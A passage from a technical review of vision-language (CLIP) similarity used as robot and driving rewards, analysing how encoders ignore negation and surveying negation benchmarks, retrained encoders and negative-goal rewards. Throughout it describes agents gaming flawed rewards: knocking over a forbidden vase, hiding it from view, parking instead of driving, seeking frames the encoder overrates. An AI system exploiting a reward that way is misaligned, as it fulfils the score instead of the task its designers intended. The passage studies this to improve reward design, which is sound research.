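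The two causes reinforce each other, because when few captions contain negation, a batch is even less likely to include two captions that differ only by a negation. The evidence doesn't separate the causes well. If scarcity were the only cause, models trained on medical text should do better, since clinical reports often state that a condition is absent. But on chest X-rays, two medical models lost 15.8 and 33.2 points when Alhamoud and colleagues replaced a choice between two conditions with a choice between "shows" and "does not show" one condition. This is only weak evidence against scarcity as the sole cause, because the paper doesn't report how many negated captions were in those models' training sets. Retraining CLIP on captions rich in negation is a stronger test, which the next section covers.

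### From captions to rewards

What affirmation bias would do to a reward can be worked out for the cup and the vase. The prompt is "a cup on the table, without knocking over the vase". Let g stand for a cup on the table, v for a visible vase and k for a knocked-over vase. The calculation makes four assumptions:

1. g, v and k are unit vectors at right angles to one another.
2. Each encoder adds up the features it finds, with equal weight, and scales the sum to length one.
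3. The text encoder includes every feature that the prompt mentions and gives no weight to "without".
4. A fallen vase adds k to the frame and leaves v in place.

The prompt's vector is then (g + v + k)/√3. A frame with the cup in place and the vase upright has the vector (g + v)/√2, and its cosine with the prompt's vector is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. The scores for the other frames are computed the same way. The last column gives the scores for the shorter prompt "a cup on the table", whose vector is g.

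| Frame | Score with the full prompt | Score with "a cup on the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Cup not yet placed, vase upright | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Cup not yet placed, vase knocked over | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Cup placed, vase upright | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Cup placed, vase knocked over | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Cup placed, vase out of view | 0.58 | 1.00 |

With the full prompt, the forbidden outcome has the highest score. Starting from the first row, knocking over the vase raises the score by 0.24, exactly as much as placing the cup, so the prohibition acts as a second goal. If the arm knocks over the vase after placing the cup, with 60 frames left, its undiscounted return rises by 60 × 0.18 ≈ 11, so training would favour policies that do both.

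With the shorter prompt, the fallen vase scores below the upright one, so leaving the prohibition out works better in this example. This happens only because any extra feature in a frame lowers its cosine with g, which is also why the frame without a vase scores highest. Omitting the prohibition is therefore not a reliable way to protect the vase.

Because the full prompt mentions the vase, moving an upright vase out of view lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.58, so the robot gains nothing by hiding it. It has no reason to hide a fallen vase either, since a fallen vase scores highest.

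The third assumption is too strong, given that "no" leaves a small trace in CLIP's embeddings. To allow for this, let the prompt be proportional to g + v + ck, where c is the weight that remains on "knocked over" after "without" has had its effect. Full affirmation bias is c = 1, and a true reversal is c = −1. With the cup in place, the fallen vase scores lower than the upright one when

(2 + c)/√3 < 2/√2, that is, when c < 0.45

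So "without" would only need to remove a little over half of the phrase's weight, not reverse its meaning. But this leeway again comes from the length of the frame's vector, and it disappears if a fallen vase replaces a feature instead of adding one. Suppose an upright vase has its own feature u, which k replaces when the vase falls. The two frames are then (g + v + u)/√3 and (g + v + k)/√3, and the frame with the fallen vase scores lower only if c is below 0. This version seems more realistic for a change of pose. The overlap between CLIP's affirmative and negated captions suggests that c is much closer to 1 than to 0.

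The sizes of these numbers mean little because real CLIP similarities are far less spread out, and real features are neither orthogonal nor equally strong. The calculation shows the sign of the incentive under affirmation bias, but it doesn't show how fast a robot would learn from it.

### When the clause has no effect

A negated clause affects the robot's behavior only if what it names varies between frames. Suppose the prompt for the cup task ends in "with no elephants". Read as a bag of words, the clause adds an elephant feature e, which is orthogonal to every frame the robot can produce. The prompt becomes (g + e)/√2, which multiplies every score by about 0.71, so the ranking of frames and the best policy don't change.

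The red zone gives a similar result with a feature that is always present. If m stands for the robot at the goal and z for a visible red zone, the prompt "a robot at the goal, avoiding the red zone" becomes (m + z)/√2. Since the fixed camera always shows the zone, a frame with the robot at the goal is also (m + z)/√2 and scores 1.00. Every other frame is z and scores 0.71 whether the robot is inside or outside the zone, so the reward doesn't penalize entering it. Without the clause, the two scores would be 0.71 and 0. Because the reward takes only two values in either case, the clause just rescales it and adds a constant, which doesn't change the best policy in episodes of fixed length.

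This holds only while the red zone looks the same in every frame. With a camera mounted on the robot, the red patch would look larger as the robot approached. A model that scores "red zone" by how prominently it appears would then reward driving towards it. The same could happen with the fixed camera if the image encoder has a feature for a robot standing on a red patch, because the prompt mentions both.

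A designer who only checks whether the robot completes its task would not be able to tell these cases apart. A clause that has no effect may go unnoticed for a long time, since a robot taking a direct route to the goal may never enter the zone.

### Evidence from rewards and trained agents

Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about rewards. Multiple-choice tests and VALSE compare sentences for a fixed image, while a reward compares images for a fixed sentence. Some sentences score higher than others on almost any image, which can decide a multiple-choice question but adds the same amount to every frame's reward. Retrieval also compares images for a fixed sentence. One could test polarity exactly with NegBench's paired images by counting how often a negated sentence scores higher for the image without the object, but the published results include only recall@5 and multiple-choice accuracy.

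No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent on a similarity reward from a negated prompt. A modest extension of existing work would be to train the same robot with and without the negated clause and count the violations.

The closest evidence on rewards comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on recordings of expert play in three games, to score how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. They then altered matching pairs so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. One alteration put "do not do" in front of the instruction. The models still gave the altered pairs high similarity scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on shared words, and give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which the metric treats as similar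 although they lead to different states. The bias therefore appears even in models built to be rewards and fine-tuned on the games themselves. However, the negated instructions were used only to test the scores, and no agent trained on them.

Huang and colleagues did train agents on the ordinary instructions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave a room, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs. Across the three games, agents given either of two similarity rewards scored lower than agents given only the game's own rare rewards. In a separate test with artificial errors, small rewards in the wrong places hurt final performance more than missing rewards did. Under affirmation bias, a negated prompt would produce this more harmful kind of error by rewarding the forbidden outcome.

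Their remedy gives a single reward of 1 once the similarity passes a threshold, and lowers that reward for instructions that the model detects too often. It improved the average score for both rewards, but a threshold can't correct a similarity score that is higher when the prohibition is violated. They set the threshold from the scores of correct examples. In the toy calculation, a correct frame scores 0.82, so the threshold can be at most 0.82, and a frame with a knocked-over vase, which scores 1.00, also passes.

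Vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction directly into robot movements without using a reward, have also followed negated instructions badly. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them in ten simulated scenarios with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. After training on affirmative instructions, a leading model, π0.5, succeeded in 2.60% of attempts in simulation and 12.4% on real robots. In a scene with a hamburger, fries and chips, picking at random would respect the exclusion two times out of three. Rates this low suggest that naming the forbidden item drew the robot towards it, although unfamiliar wording could also have disrupted the movements. The same model reached 88.45% in simulation with small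 added layers trained on negated instructions, so a lack of skill does not explain its low score.

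## Whether encoders trained on negation solve the problem

If CLIP ignores "no" because the word seldom mattered in its training, training in which it does matter might correct affirmation bias. In the more realistic version of the vase calculation, the weight c left on "knocked over" after "without" had to fall below 0, so it isn't enough for a retrained encoder to ignore whatever follows "without", which would only bring c to 0.

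### Training on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues first tried to fix the training data. They took about ten million captioned web images from the CC12M collection and identified plausible objects missing from each one, much as they had for NegBench's unlabelled material. A language model then wrote three new captions per image that mentioned these missing objects. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on the resulting 30 million captions with the usual contrastive loss.

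On COCO, recall@5 for negated captions rose from 48.0% to 57.8%, and the gap between ordinary and negated captions shrank from 6.8 points to 0.7. However, fine-tuning on the original CC12M captions, with no negation added, raised recall on negated captions to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from further training on captioned images in general.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 16.3% to 14.7%. One likely reason is that the negated statement in a retrieval caption is always true of the right image, so a model can close the gap by ignoring the statement (c = 0). But the multiple-choice questions require it to tell true negations from false ones.

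To teach this, the researchers wrote another 40 million captions, four per image, of which one is true and three are hard negatives. Write s(x, t) for the scaled similarity between image x and text t. The extra loss for image x with captions t₁ to t₄ is

L_MCQ = −log [ exp s(x, t_true) / Σ_j exp s(x, t_j) ]

and the total loss is αL_CLIP + (1 − α)L_MCQ. The weight α sets the balance between the two:

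| α | Recall@5 on COCO, ordinary captions | Multiple choice on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (contrastive loss only) | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.99 | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| 0.9 | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 54.7% |
| 0 (multiple-choice loss only) | 33.9% | 61.0% |

A weight of just 1% on the new loss more than triples accuracy. Higher weights make retrieval much worse, and a reward model needs that ability too, since it still has to recognise a cup on a table.

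These figures come from the first preprint. The revised paper reports a score for unmodified CLIP that is more than twice as high, so the preprint's gain of 30.6 points is not a reliable measure of the training's effect. The trade-off in the table is less affected because it compares fine-tuned models with each other.

### Comparing captions or comparing images

The multiple-choice loss has another limitation that more data of the same kind would not remove: like the benchmark's questions, it compares captions, not images. Suppose a model gives these invented scores:

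| Frame | "a table with a vase" | "a table with no vase" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Table with a vase | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The true caption scores higher in each row, so the model answers both questions correctly. But if the prompt is "a table with no vase", the rewards are the scores in the last column, where the frame with the vase scores higher. The loss is computed row by row, so it does not penalize this error. The difference between the columns ranks the frames correctly (0.05 for the bare table and −0.07 for the one with a vase), which is one reason to subtract the similarity to a description of the forbidden state.

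*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegRefCOCOg, a benchmark that does compare images. Each test pairs a phrase, such as "a couch on the floor in front of a wall with no windows", with two patches of the same photograph. Both patches show the same type of object, but only one fits the phrase, and the model succeeds if it scores that patch higher. The phrases negate actions and attributes as well as objects. Of the benchmarks in this section, NegRefCOCOg comes closest to the polarity requirement. Ordinary CLIP gets between 57% and 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

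They trained their own encoder, NegationCLIP, on 229,000 captions. For 147,000 of these, they chose the missing objects with a procedure much like NegBench's. They made the other 82,000 from a collection of questions about pictures, using only those answered "no". For example, a caption about a cat and the question "Is the cat sleeping?" become a caption about "a not-sleeping cat". Such captions matter for prohibitions like the one on the fallen vase, which concern the state of an object that should be present.

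Park and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder, with the ordinary contrastive loss. In the smallest model, the score on NegRefCOCOg rose from 57.7% to 64.1%, and accuracy on VALSE's existence questions rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. Training on only the captions made from questions did as well on NegRefCOCOg (64.3%) as training on both sets. A larger model improved from 57.3% to 63.0%, so size again gave no advantage. Better captions improve the scores even without a special loss, but the encoder still scores the wrong patch higher more than a third of the time.

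### Changing the loss

ConCLIP, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a different loss. As Xu describes it, each training image comes with its caption and a version of that caption that negates something the image shows, and the loss pushes the image's vector away from the negated version. On CC-Neg, the benchmark made for this task, ConCLIP scores the true caption higher 99.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for CLIP.

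That score is less impressive than it looks because, as Park and colleagues point out, CC-Neg treats every caption with a negation as false, so a model can pass by giving a lower score to any caption that contains "no". ConCLIP seems to have learned something close to this. Alhamoud and colleagues found that, besides placing "no dog" and "no cat" close together, it mapped every template sentence of the form "This image includes X but not Y" to one location. They also found that it got 0% of template questions right when the correct answer was a plain affirmation.

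A reward built on such an encoder would be useless. If every negated prompt has the same vector m, the reward is

R(s) = cos(m, v(s))

whether the prompt says "no vase" or "no people". A room with a vase and nobody in it violates one prompt and satisfies the other, yet it gets the same reward from both. Prompts that combine a goal with a prohibition collapse too, so "a cup on the table but no fallen vase" would lose the cup along with the vase. The robot would learn to produce whatever frames happen to lie near m.

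In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found that ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet when used to search for "a kitchen with no fridge". They also tested it on 900 short queries over a collection of 25,000 images, using a generative model to check whether the top image showed the right scene without the excluded thing. ConCLIP passed on 30.7% of queries, compared with 44.9% for ordinary CLIP. ConCLIP did about as well as CLIP on NegBench's longer captions, but prompts for rewards are usually short, so they are closer to the queries on which it did worse.

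Xu's Omni-NegCLIP trains on both presence-based and absence-based negation. For false negated captions, the loss pushes image and caption apart, as in ConCLIP. For true ones, it pulls them together, and an extra term keeps the vector of the negated caption away from that of the original caption. Only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers and its final projection change, because tests of single layers showed that the early ones learned negation better. These are the results for the smallest model:

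| Encoder | CC-Neg (two captions, one image) | NegRefCOCOg (two patches, one phrase) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| ConCLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

Omni-NegCLIP combines the strengths of the other two. When Xu removed the term that pulls images towards true negated captions, the score on NegRefCOCOg fell to 54.8%, below ordinary CLIP's. So training against false negations alone seems to harm the comparison that a reward relies on. The paper's headline gains of up to 52.65% and 12.50% are relative, equal to 34.3 and 7.3 percentage points. The best score on NegRefCOCOg at any model size is 65.5%.

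### Leaving CLIP's weights alone

Fine-tuning can damage what CLIP already does well. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep CLIP frozen and add small networks around it, in a method they call CLIPGlasses. It scores an image and a sentence in four steps:

1. A classifier checks whether the sentence contains a negation. If it doesn't, the ordinary CLIP score stands.
2. A module called Lens extracts a vector for the negated content. From "no dog", it should recover the vector that CLIP gives to "This image shows a dog".
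3. A module called Frame looks at the text and the image and predicts a weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. The final score is S = S₀ − λ · max(S_neg, 0), where S₀ is the ordinary similarity and S_neg is the image's similarity to the extracted vector.

The minus sign represents the reversal, so the text vector no longer has to. Removing the weight lowers accuracy on CC-Neg from 96.6% to 63.7%. On NegBench's COCO questions, which differ from the training data, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% and ConCLIP 25.7%. The comparison omits plain CLIP and uses the first preprint's figure of 10.2% for NegCLIP, so it doesn't show whether the method beats an unmodified model. Accuracy on the ImageNet classification test fell by only 0.6 points with CLIPGlasses, compared with 2.9 for ConCLIP.

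Whether this would protect the vase depends on what Lens extracts. In the vase calculation, with the cup in place, an upright vase scored 0.82 against the full prompt and a fallen one scored 1.00. If Lens extracts "knocked over", the fallen vase's score becomes 1.00 − 0.58λ, which is below 0.82 once λ exceeds about 0.32. But Lens was trained on negated objects, so it might extract "vase". The upright vase then scores 0.82 − 0.71λ and the fallen one still scores 1.00 − 0.58λ, so the fallen vase scores higher than the upright one for every λ. Above λ ≈ 0.73, moving the vase out of view scores higher than either.

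Another risk is that λ changes with the image, so a robot could raise its reward by finding images for which Frame predicts a weak penalty, without doing anything about the forbidden state.

Sammani and colleagues make a smaller change. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the negated versions, using the activations inside CLIP's text encoder. At layer 4 it was right at least 99% of the time. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction w for negation. To process a negated query, they shift the activation h at every layer towards that direction:

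h ← (1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

Here α is the strength of the shift. A value of 0.13 worked best, and much larger values damaged the rest of the sentence's meaning.

On the 900 short queries, steering raised the share of correct top images from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP model fine-tuned on NegBench's data reached 53.1%, and with a smaller judge model it scored higher than steering (55.9% against 53.7%), so the two methods are roughly level. On a set of only ten queries for unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper, steering ranked a correct image first for eight queries, compared with six for CLIP and five for each of two fine-tuned models.

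The classifier detects that a caption contains a negation, not what the caption negates. If the method added w to the final text vector, it would change a frame's score by the same amount for "no vase" and "no people". Any effect specific to the vase must arise inside the encoder, where later layers combine the shifted activation with the rest of the sentence. The search results suggest this happens to some extent.

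The earlier retrieval gains were measured with Recall@5, which counts only one image as correct per caption, although many images can match a caption about a kitchen without people. Sammani and colleagues therefore scored the NegBench captions again with the same judge. When the top image showed the right scene, it also left out the excluded object about 85% of the time for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the model fine-tuned on NegBench's data. NegCLIP found the right scene far more often than CLIP (62.0% against 47.2%), but this improvement in matching scenes is little evidence of better handling of negation.

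### The argument that no cosine space can do it

All these gains are partial, and Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that this is unavoidable. Their claim concerns any pair of encoders that turns images and texts into vectors of length one and compares them by cosine, however well trained. Let i(x) be the vector of an image of x, t(x) that of the text "x" and t(¬x) that of "not x". They set four conditions for an ideal space:

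1. **Content.** An image is closer to the text for something it shows than to the text for something it doesn't show.
2. **Binding.** A red car beside a black ball and a black car beside a red ball get different vectors.
3. **Position.** Images with the same objects in different places or arrangements get different vectors.
4. **Negation.** Three inequalities hold for distinct x and y:
 - t(x) · t(¬x) < t(y) · t(¬x)
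 - i(x) · t(¬x) < i(x) · t(y)
 - t(x) · t(y) < t(¬x) · t(¬y)

The last inequality reflects the fact that "not a cup" and "not a vase" are both true of most things, while nothing is both a cup and a vase. The paper argues that a space that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. For negation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The vector for a scene with two objects should be as close as possible to the vectors of both objects and as far as possible from those of all others. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best position is the sum of the two, scaled to length one.
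2. In a space arranged like this, the first two negation inequalities require t(¬x) = −t(x).
3. But then t(¬x) · t(¬y) = t(x) · t(y), because the two minus signs cancel, and the third inequality fails.

The second step needs more than the inequalities themselves. Give every object its own axis, let the image and the text of an object share a vector, and add one spare axis w at right angles to all the others. Then define

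t(¬x) = (w − t(x)) / √2

The similarity between "x" and "not x" is −0.71, and between "y" and "not x" it is 0, so the first two inequalities hold. Two different negations have a similarity of 0.5, while the objects they negate have a similarity of 0, so the third holds too. The content condition is also met. Negated texts have to be exact opposites only if "x" and "not x" must be as far apart as possible, which a reward doesn't require.

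The spare axis in this construction is a general direction for negation, much like the one Sammani and colleagues found in CLIP's text encoder. Their result shows that negated sentences share something like w, but not that CLIP also has the −t(x) part, which lowers the score for the specific thing the prompt forbids. A top-image success rate of 54% suggests this part is weak.

The paper's argument about binding is a bigger problem for a prompt that prohibits a fallen vase. Suppose "lying down" adds the same vector to any object, and a scene is the sum of its objects. Then an upright cup beside a fallen vase has the same vector as a fallen cup beside an upright vase, because both sums contain the same four terms. No prompt could penalise one scene without penalising the other. The proof allows for random noise but assumes that the attribute has the same main effect on every object. It would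 not apply to an encoder with a separate feature for a fallen vase, and a designer with one prohibition needs only one such feature. CLIP as it stands scores 20% to 22% on a binding test where guessing gives 25%.

Kang and colleagues also found that CLIP's similarity between a photograph and the name of an object in it falls as the number of objects rises. Beyond six to eight objects, the photograph is about as similar to the names as an image of random noise is. In a cluttered room, a forbidden object might therefore barely change the score.

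Their remedy replaces the single cosine with a small neural network, which computes the score from the similarities between every word piece of the text and every patch of the image. On a test of spatial relations, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7%. On NegBench's COCO questions, accuracy rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%, and a version trained on synthetic scenes did worse than CLIP. The researchers suggest that their template captions differ too much from NegBench's natural ones. Still, the smaller gain fits the view that the single cosine is a bigger obstacle for spatial relations, such as a robot standing inside a red zone, than for the word "no".

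### From a better score to a better reward

Even a much better encoder would be tested harder as a reward model than it is by any of these benchmarks. The images in a benchmark don't depend on the encoder's mistakes, but an agent in training keeps whatever behaviour increases its reward, so it tends to find the frames that the encoder scores too highly.

Suppose an encoder ranks an allowed frame above a forbidden one 65% of the time, about the best result on NegRefCOCOg, and the robot can reach ten different forbidden frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden frame outscores the allowed one is 1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 99%. With 95% accuracy, it is still 40%. Errors on similar frames are not independent, so the true risk could be lower, but a robot can also reach far more than ten frames.

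The frames also resemble each other more closely than the test images do. Two patches of a photograph may show different couches in front of different walls, while successive frames from a robot's camera show the same room with the vase tilted a little further. The score has to fall steadily enough across these frames for the agent to learn to stop. A simulator's plain textures also differ from the photographs used for fine-tuning.

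None of the six papers reports training an agent with its encoder or scoring method. The closest experiments are in image generation, where the text vector guides what the generator draws. Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's text encoder into the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on 107 prompts with negations. The share of pictures that showed the subject and left out the excluded thing rose from 29.5% to 44.9%, so more than half still failed.

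## Describing the forbidden state and subtracting it

A negative goal avoids the negating word, because the minus sign is in the reward formula and not in the prompt. Let n be the embedding of a negative goal such as "a vase lying on its side", p the embedding of an ordinary goal and v(s) the embedding of the frame, all with length one. The reward is

R(s) = α · cos(p, v(s)) − β · cos(n, v(s)) = (αp − βn) · v(s)

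where α and β are positive weights. The right-hand side shows that the subtraction amounts to a single prompt vector, αp − βn, which points away from the forbidden state. CLIP's text encoder should produce something like it for "a cup on the table, without a fallen vase", but doesn't. CLIPGlasses learned to perform a similar subtraction when it met a negated sentence, whereas here the designer does it by hand. Since the reward still compares the frame with one vector, the limits of a single cosine remain. It may still confuse a fallen vase beside an upright cup with the reverse.

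Most of the evidence comes from simulated driving, where the forbidden state is a collision.

### A prompt for a collision

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, used a negative goal and no positive one:

R(s) = 1 − cos(n, v(s))

They argue that there are countless ways to drive safely, so "drive safely" doesn't correspond to any particular picture, while a collision has a recognisable look. They tested this in Highway-env, a simple simulator where the agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses when to change lane or speed. The researchers replaced the simulator's coloured rectangles with more realistic cars, and CLIP scored a top-down picture of the road. The negative goal was "White car collides with a blue car."

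For comparison, one agent was trained on plain similarity to "White car drives safely" and another on a constant reward at every step. All three agents trained on a four-lane road and then drove on busier ones. A run counted as a success if the car lasted 30 time steps without a collision.

| Traffic in the test | Collision prompt, subtracted | "Drives safely" prompt | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
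| Four lanes, density 2 (as in training) | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Five lanes, density 2.5 | 88.2% | 47.1% | 88.2% |
| Five lanes, density 3 | 64.7% | 29.4% | 52.9% |

Each percentage is based on 17 test runs. The collision prompt beat the "drives safely" prompt by five to seven runs in every setting. It also did at least as well as its counterpart in every setting when the reward model received video clips or written descriptions of the traffic instead of single images.

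These results are harder to interpret because the constant reward, which uses no language, matched the collision prompt in two settings and trailed it by only two runs in the third. Its agent learned to avoid crashes because a crash cuts off all later reward. LORD's formula creates the same incentive. If CLIP's similarities are around 0.25, then 1 − cos is about 0.75 in every frame, while plain similarity to "drives safely" is only about 0.25. The two rewards therefore differ both in the prompt and in the size of the survival bonus relative to the noise in the similarities. A fairer test would give both the same average, for instance by adding 0.5 to the "drives safely" score.

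The collision prompt probably had some effect of its own. The video version succeeded in 14 of 17 runs in the densest traffic, compared with 9 for the constant reward, although two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Ye and colleagues also plotted the rewards against the distance and relative speed of the car in front, and found that collisions received lower rewards with all three kinds of input, so the score for collisions seems to move in the direction that polarity requires.

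In the version with written descriptions, a negation reappeared in the observation. A program described a safe moment as "No foreseeable collision in 5s.", and a text-only encoder compared this with the collision prompt. In the paper's example, the safe description still earned a higher reward than a collision warning. This fits the earlier finding that a text-only encoder can separate negated sentences from affirmative ones.

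### When standing still is safest

On the four-lane road, the agent with the constant reward covered 610 metres in 30 steps, or about 20 metres per step. The other scores in the paper confirm that it had learned to drive at almost exactly 20 metres per second, the slowest speed the simulator allowed. The agent with the collision prompt drove only a little faster, at about 23 metres per second.

The same incentive favours parking in a simulator where cars can stop. In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) retrained LORD in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator with continuous control of steering, throttle and brakes. In the test, the car averaged 0.17 km/h and completed none of the ten routes. They note that CARLA has harder controls and more complex images than Highway-env. CARLA also differs in letting the car stop, which may explain more of the result.

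Another agent in the same study received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It averaged 0.37 km/h and also failed on every route. No policy can earn more than 0 under this reward, and a parked car earns 0. When a reward only penalises a forbidden state, an agent can therefore maximise it without doing the task.

Leaving out the penalty didn't help by itself. Three CLIP rewards with positive goals, including one based on "a car is driving safely", produced average speeds between 0.20 and 0.53 km/h and no successes. None of them rewarded the car for making progress. When Huang and colleagues added a speed reward to LORD, the car averaged 18.9 km/h and its success rate rose to 0.67. This version also had the highest average collision speed of all the methods they tested, 2.80 km/h.

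In the cup task, an arm rewarded only for low similarity to "a vase lying on its side" could score well by not moving, which would keep the vase safe but never get the cup to the table.

### Two prompts and a target speed

VLM-RL, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a positive and a negative goal with equal weights of 0.5. The positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the negative one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". (The figures here come from the preprint of December 2024. The journal version appeared in *Transportation Research Part C* in 2025.)

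The weighted difference between the two similarities, d, doesn't serve as the reward directly. It sets a target speed:

1. Restrict d to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescale it, so that q = (d + 0.03)/0.03 lies between 0 and 1.
2. Set the target speed to q times the maximum speed.
3. Compute a speed reward, 1 − |actual speed − target speed| / maximum speed.
4. Multiply it by three factors between 0 and 1, for staying near the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and not swerving.

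Suppose the maximum speed is 30 km/h and d is −0.02. Then q is 1/3 and the target is 10 km/h. A car going 10 km/h gets a speed reward of 1, and a car going 20 km/h gets 0.67.

So the method penalises driving too fast in a scene that looks like a collision, but it doesn't penalise the scene itself. If d is −0.03 or lower, the target speed is 0 and a stationary car earns the full speed reward. A car parked beside a wreck can score as high as a car travelling at full speed on a clear road, so this part of the reward doesn't meet the polarity requirement. A crash reduces the total reward by ending the episode, which prevents the car from earning further positive rewards.

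Huang and colleagues trained each version three times for a million steps and tested the best checkpoint from each run on ten routes.

| Reward in CARLA | Average speed | Average collision speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0.17 km/h | 0.02 km/h | 0.00 |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 km/h | 2.80 km/h | 0.67 |
| VLM-RL, positive goal only | 19.4 km/h | 1.47 km/h | 0.75 |
| VLM-RL, negative goal only | 19.2 km/h | 0.94 km/h | 0.77 |
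| VLM-RL, both goals | 19.3 km/h | 0.02 km/h | 0.93 |

If each trained agent drove every route once, 0.93 corresponds to 28 of 30 trips and 0.77 to 23. That is a sizeable difference for a small sample. The training figures point the same way, with 4.4 completed routes per episode for both goals and about three for either goal alone. Even so, 68% of the episodes at the end of training with both goals included a collision. (These episodes could be up to three kilometres long.)

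The table doesn't include a version with no prompts, in which the target speed is fixed and only the lane and steering factors vary. Without that version, readers can't tell how much of the 0.75 or 0.77 comes from CLIP.

The paper also includes proofs that the two-goal reward is effective and robust. The proof of effectiveness assumes that the embeddings accurately capture what the images and prompts mean, which is the point in doubt. The proof of robustness shows that a small change in the frame's embedding can change the reward only slightly. But the same bound holds for a single similarity, so it doesn't show any advantage to using two.

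### The negation left in the positive prompt

VLM-RL's positive goal includes "with no car accidents", the kind of phrase that negative goals are supposed to replace. If CLIP treats this phrase as a mention of accidents, the positive goal partly rewards accidents, which the negative goal penalises.

Let r stand for a clear road and a for an accident, at right angles to each other. Read as a bag of words, the positive prompt is (r + a)/√2. Take the negative prompt to be a. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined vector is

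½ (r + a)/√2 − ½ a ≈ 0.35r − 0.15a

With the shorter prompt "the road is clear", the reward would be 0.50r − 0.50a. The extra phrase would therefore cancel about 70% of the penalty on accidents. Without the negative goal, an accident would count as much as a clear road.

The paper's plots of CLIP's scores give mixed evidence. When the car drove into the back of another, similarity to the positive goal fell, as it should. In a side collision it didn't fall noticeably, and the difference between the two similarities dropped only because similarity to the negative goal peaked. Affirmation bias could explain the side-collision scores, but so could a failure to detect that the road was no longer clear.

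A control for this phrase would keep everything else the same and compare three positive goals:

- "the road is clear"
- "the road is clear with no car accidents"
- "the road is clear with car accidents"

The third prompt is odd, but it differs from the second only in the word "no". If CLIP uses that word, the second prompt should work better than the third. If CLIP treats the prompts as bags of words, the second and third should perform about equally, and the first should do better than both. Each prompt would need testing with and without the negative goal, since the subtraction can hide the fault. Scoring the recorded collisions with all three prompts would be a simpler first step because it requires no training.

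Affirmation bias can't explain all the results, however. The version with only the negative goal contains no negated phrase, yet adding the positive goal still raised the success rate from 0.77 to 0.93. Perhaps "the road is clear" provides useful information about when to speed up.

### Why a larger CLIP noticed the collision

Huang and colleagues used four CLIP models, ranging from 86 million to over a billion parameters, to score a recording of a side collision. The smallest model's score stayed near −0.02 throughout. The largest model's score dropped to −0.14 while the cars were in contact and rose again as they separated.

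This is consistent with NegBench, where larger models were no better at negation, because the two tests measure different abilities. A negative goal describes the forbidden state directly, so the text encoder has no negation to process. The difficult part is for the image encoder to detect that two cars are touching. The largest model also processes images in finer detail, dividing a frame of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches, while the smallest divides it into 49.

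The evidence that model size matters is one recorded collision, and the trained agents didn't improve steadily with model size. The second-largest model led to the fewest collisions, but its car drove at only about 2 km/h. The third-largest model produced the fastest car and the most collisions. The smallest model's car covered about as much distance as the largest model's, at a lower speed. If the limits of −0.03 and 0 applied to all four models, a score stuck near −0.02 would keep the target speed at a third of the maximum whatever happened on the road, which would explain the slow driving. The limits would then need adjusting for each model.

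A model that recognises collisions still won't penalise other dangers. In another recording, the car left the road, and similarity to both the positive goal and the collision prompt fell, so the difference between them hardly changed. Ye and colleagues suggest adding further negative goals, such as running a red light or occupying an emergency lane. Each would need to be recognisable in the image.

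### The vase calculation with a subtraction

In the earlier calculation, the frame with the vase knocked over scored highest for the prompt "a cup on the table, without knocking over the vase". The designer can replace that prompt with the goal "a cup on the table" and the negative goal "a vase knocked over". With the same features (g for the cup on the table, v for a visible vase and k for knocked over), the goal is g and the negative goal is (v + k)/√2. The weights are 0.5 each.

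| Frame | Score with "a cup on the table" alone | Score with the fallen vase subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cup not yet placed, vase upright | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Cup not yet placed, vase knocked over | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Cup placed, vase upright | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Cup placed, vase knocked over | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Cup placed, vase out of view | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The subtraction makes the reward correctly higher for the upright vase than for the fallen one. Knocking the vase over now lowers the reward by 0.15 per frame before the robot places the cup and by 0.22 per frame afterwards.

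But the highest-scoring frame is the one without the vase. Getting an upright vase out of view raises the score by 0.40, almost as much as placing the cup (0.46). The prompt "a vase knocked over" partly matches an upright vase, because both are vases, so the subtraction lowers the score whenever the vase is visible. With the cup prompt alone, hiding the vase already raised the score 41% as much as placing the cup, and the subtraction increases that to 87%.

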